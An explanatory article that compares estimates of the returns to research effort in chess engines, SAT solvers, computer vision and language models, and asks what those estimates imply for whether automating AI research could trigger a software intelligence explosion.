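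If AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is below 1, progress slows with each doubling but can still be fast for a while. In Forethought's example, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, efficiency rises about 30-fold in just under a year.

### Estimates for five kinds of software

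In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared ways of estimating r and tried them on several fields. The table shows their central estimates and an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The last column applies the formula above as if each r described how efficiently AI researchers run.

| Field | Central r | Interval | Measure of research effort | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
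|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | – | Research spending, adjusted for wages | 4.4 times |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Tests of proposed changes | 1.15 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Includes 1 | Authors of relevant papers | 0.94 times |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Authors of relevant papers | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Includes 1 | Authors of relevant papers | 0.77 times |
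| SAT solvers | 3.5 | Includes 1 | Authors of relevant papers | 0.61 times |

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Stockfish's developers measure the rating gain from each update, and Epoch AI converted these gains into savings in computation. This detail let Erdil and colleagues model steady improvement, random fluctuations and sudden jumps, such as the switch to a neural network in 2020. The standard error is 0.15, so an r of 1 is just over one standard error above the estimate.

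For each of the other four software fields, Epoch AI had only one data point for progress, an average growth rate over several years. It started with a wide range of plausible values and used the growth rate to narrow that range. One data point can't show whether the Jones model fits the field, and the starting assumptions still affect the estimate. Epoch AI therefore gives the most weight to chess, which it considers weak evidence against an explosion if AI research resembles chess research.

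A field can improve more slowly than another and still have a higher r. SAT solvers took about four and a half years to halve the computation they needed, six times as long as image classifiers took in Erdil and Besiroglu's study of computer vision. But the estimated r for SAT solvers is two and a half times that for image classifiers, because the number of authors working on SAT also grew slowly.

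### Can these estimates separate machine learning from other software?

The two machine learning fields in the table fall between the older ones, with chess and linear programming below them and SAT solvers above. The uncertainty range for every software field also includes an r of 1. The table therefore gives no sign that machine learning is unusual in how gains get harder to find, but the uncertainty is large enough that it could hide a substantial difference.

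Ho and Whitfill later added language models, with a central estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.1 to 3.2). If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the gap between language models and chess is a little over twice its standard error, which would normally count as a real difference. The gap between computer vision and chess is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

However, the estimate for language models uses the number of papers to measure research effort, while the one for chess uses the number of tests. Each Stockfish test takes thousands of games, so the number of tests depends on available computing power as well as the developers' work. If the number of tests grew faster than the number of developers, counting developers instead would give chess a higher r.

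The chess estimate may also be too low because converting rating points to computation can undercount halvings. For versions 14 and 17 in one-minute games, conversion gave only a little over half as many halvings as direct measurement. If the true number of halvings over the whole record were just 20 percent higher than the converted number, r would reach 1.

The US economy's r of 0.32, or 0.25 when Epoch AI repeated the analysis, looks very different from the r of all five software fields. Some of the difference could come from how progress is measured. Economists measure output from given amounts of labour and capital, while software researchers measure the computation needed for a fixed result. If one measure of progress rises with the square of another, its r is twice as high for the same research. The vision and reinforcement learning estimates also don't measure inference efficiency,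 which an intelligence explosion depends on.

### Whose work counts

All these estimates also depend on whose work counts as research effort. For chess, a researcher could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues point out that the narrower group often grows much faster in a new field, because it starts from a small base. Faster growth in effort means a lower r for the same progress.

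Bloom and colleagues ran into this problem with artificial light. They had a good historical record of its price, but the fall in price depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. They couldn't measure all the relevant research, so they left light out of their study. Neural networks have the same problem. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which let signals skip some of a network's layers. This idea drew heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out.

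Erdil and colleagues often found that no available measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). This doesn't mean that research is useless, because effort and efficiency both rise fairly smoothly, and a short record can't show how closely one follows the other.

### Forethought's use of the older fields

Forethought uses all five software estimates to argue that r is probably above 1. It gives the most weight to computer vision and treats chess, SAT solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning as less relevant to the most advanced AI. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning, so Forethought is not simply separating machine learning from other software.

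It then estimates r separately for algorithms in general, using Sherry and Thompson's survey. The median family of textbook algorithms improved by 28 percent a year on problems with a billion items. Dividing this by the 7 percent annual growth in research effort gives an r of about 4.

The result depends heavily on the choice of a billion items as the problem size. The table repeats the calculation for the three problem sizes in the survey. It uses logarithms, which lowers the figure of 4 to 3.6.

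| Problem size | Median yearly improvement | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand items | 6% | 0.9 |
| A million items | 15% | 2.1 |
| A billion items | 28% | 3.6 |

r can be below 1 or well above it, even with the same algorithms and the same researchers. It also varies widely between algorithm families, which the median doesn't show. If research effort grew by 7 percent a year in every family, r would be close to zero for the nearly half that barely improved and above 35 for the fastest 14 percent. An average across textbook algorithms is therefore a poor guide to any particular field, including neural networks.

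Forethought's best guess is an r between 1 and 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed. The first range makes an explosion likely, while the second leaves the question open. Forethought's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Its central estimate of r, 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, comes from computer vision.

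### Estimates from AI companies' own growth

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort at an AI company directly, using OpenAI's growth since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They expressed growth rates in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 means about a threefold rise each year. Training efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, spending on compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85.

To combine compute and staff, they weighted each by its share of the research budget. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute made up 59 percent of the total. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company, raises this to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill took the middle of that range, roughly two-thirds:

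r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is about half the one from language papers, although both describe progress in language models. It is also within the interval for chess, so the apparent difference between chess and language models depends on how the researchers measure effort.

An r near 1 is a borderline case only if compute and staff grow together. With a fixed stock of chips, only the number of AI researchers can grow. If compute contributes two-thirds of research effort, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The r that matters for an explosion is then a third of the original figure, or about 0.3. The same correction lowers the estimate from language papers to about 0.6, so all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1.

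The size of this cut depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, and the evidence from AI companies doesn't settle that. The cut also complicates estimates from older fields. Dividing the r of 3.5 for SAT solvers by three gives a value just above 1, but this assumes that SAT research depends on compute as much as AI research does. Nobody has measured the equivalent share for solver research.

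Ho and Whitfill have doubts about the model as well. Jones designed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could quickly multiply research effort a thousandfold. The model sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

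Despite these doubts, their higher estimates have become influential. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, uses the range of 1.2 to 1.9 for three branches of AI. The paper calculates that if r stayed in this range and nothing else held up research, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The range comes from counts of papers and isn't lowered to account for fixed compute, which the paper discusses separately as a possible obstacle.

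### A forecast from AI data alone

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) makes a forecast without using chess engines, solvers or textbook algorithms. It separates two ways better AI can speed up AI research. AI systems can become cheaper to run on tasks they already do, or they can take over tasks that people still do. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If people must still do some essential step, cheap AI researchers won't help much. Even systems that can do everything won't speed up research indefinitely if a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of them.

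For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates, all from machine learning. Half the weight goes to the falling price of inference after subtracting hardware gains. The other half is divided equally between training efficiency for language models, training efficiency for image classifiers, and the part of the gain in language models that doesn't depend on scale. The weighted average is a rate of 0.92 a year. Staff at the leading companies grew at 0.86, so

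r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A reduction of about 6 percent would bring the central estimate down to 1.

The average combines estimates that would lead to opposite conclusions. Inference prices alone give an r of about 1.4, while the gains that don't depend on scale give about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion driven by efficiency. The low figure may be more relevant if hardware stops growing, because the other gains came partly from growing training runs. However, it comes from experiments on small models.

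Which researchers are counted matters just as much. The next table keeps the efficiency rate at 0.92 and changes only the measure of research effort, using growth rates that Tadepalli lists.

| Research effort | Yearly growth | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and experiment compute at AI companies | 3.2-fold | 0.8 |
| Staff at the leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.07 |
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 1.23-fold | 4.4 |

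These estimates differ from each other by more than the central estimates for the five software fields do, so avoiding figures from other software doesn't make the forecast much more certain.

For the second condition, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the forecast attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. The resulting returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60 percent estimate depends on how much research time goes into long tasks, and comes from only 15 test tasks longer than four hours.

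Chess engines and solvers have no record of this kind, because better versions didn't gradually take over their developers' work. The older fields can therefore provide evidence only about the efficiency condition, which is the tighter one in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it only shows what happens when a computer draws values from the chosen ranges. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

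### Data that companies could publish

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also gets an r of about 1, by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. It finds that AI models must provide 15 percent more research effort for each point they gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities before progress can sustain its own acceleration.

Engineers at Anthropic have reported that AI made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the threshold depends on r. It would fall to about 8 percent with the estimate of 1.9 from language papers, making the reported gain just enough, and rise to about 19 percent with the chess estimate of 0.83.

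Companies have much of the information needed to narrow this range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds no public data on how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI systems that do research. Staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees, and estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain. Even total spending would be hard to interpret, because the price of compute falls rapidly while wages don't.

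Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of research effort as AI does more of the work. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, AI completed 1 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Counting only people over this period will underestimate the growth in effort and overestimate r.

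Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. These reports would help with future estimates, but researchers still couldn't fully separate the effects of staff and compute, because companies tend to increase both at once.

### Experiments to replace borrowed figures

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams to test how much progress depends on compute. If teams with ten times as much compute make only slightly more progress, fixed hardware limits progress less than the two-thirds cut implies. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how much progress comes from better data, which could matter for a software intelligence explosion if good data is hard to produce without people.

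*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests varying the amount of research labour as well. This would be expensive with human teams and cheaper with AI agents. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but informed by experience of deciding how to use researchers and compute.

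A short trial of this kind mainly measures λ, the benefit of more effort at one time. It can't measure β, how quickly gains get harder to find, and r depends on both. To measure β, researchers could give identical AI agents an old and a recent version of a program and compare how much work it takes to make each 10 percent faster. The NanoGPT speedrun and Stockfish both have long public code histories that would suit such a test. Language models have already improved SAT solvers without people editing the code.

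This test would measure how much work a gain takes in neural networks and in older software more directly than counts of authors do. The agents would need to be trained on data from before the later improvements became public, since otherwise they might reproduce those improvements from their training data. Older agents may be too weak to make much progress, so the test would work best on programs whose developers had kept recent improvements private, because newer agents could then be used.
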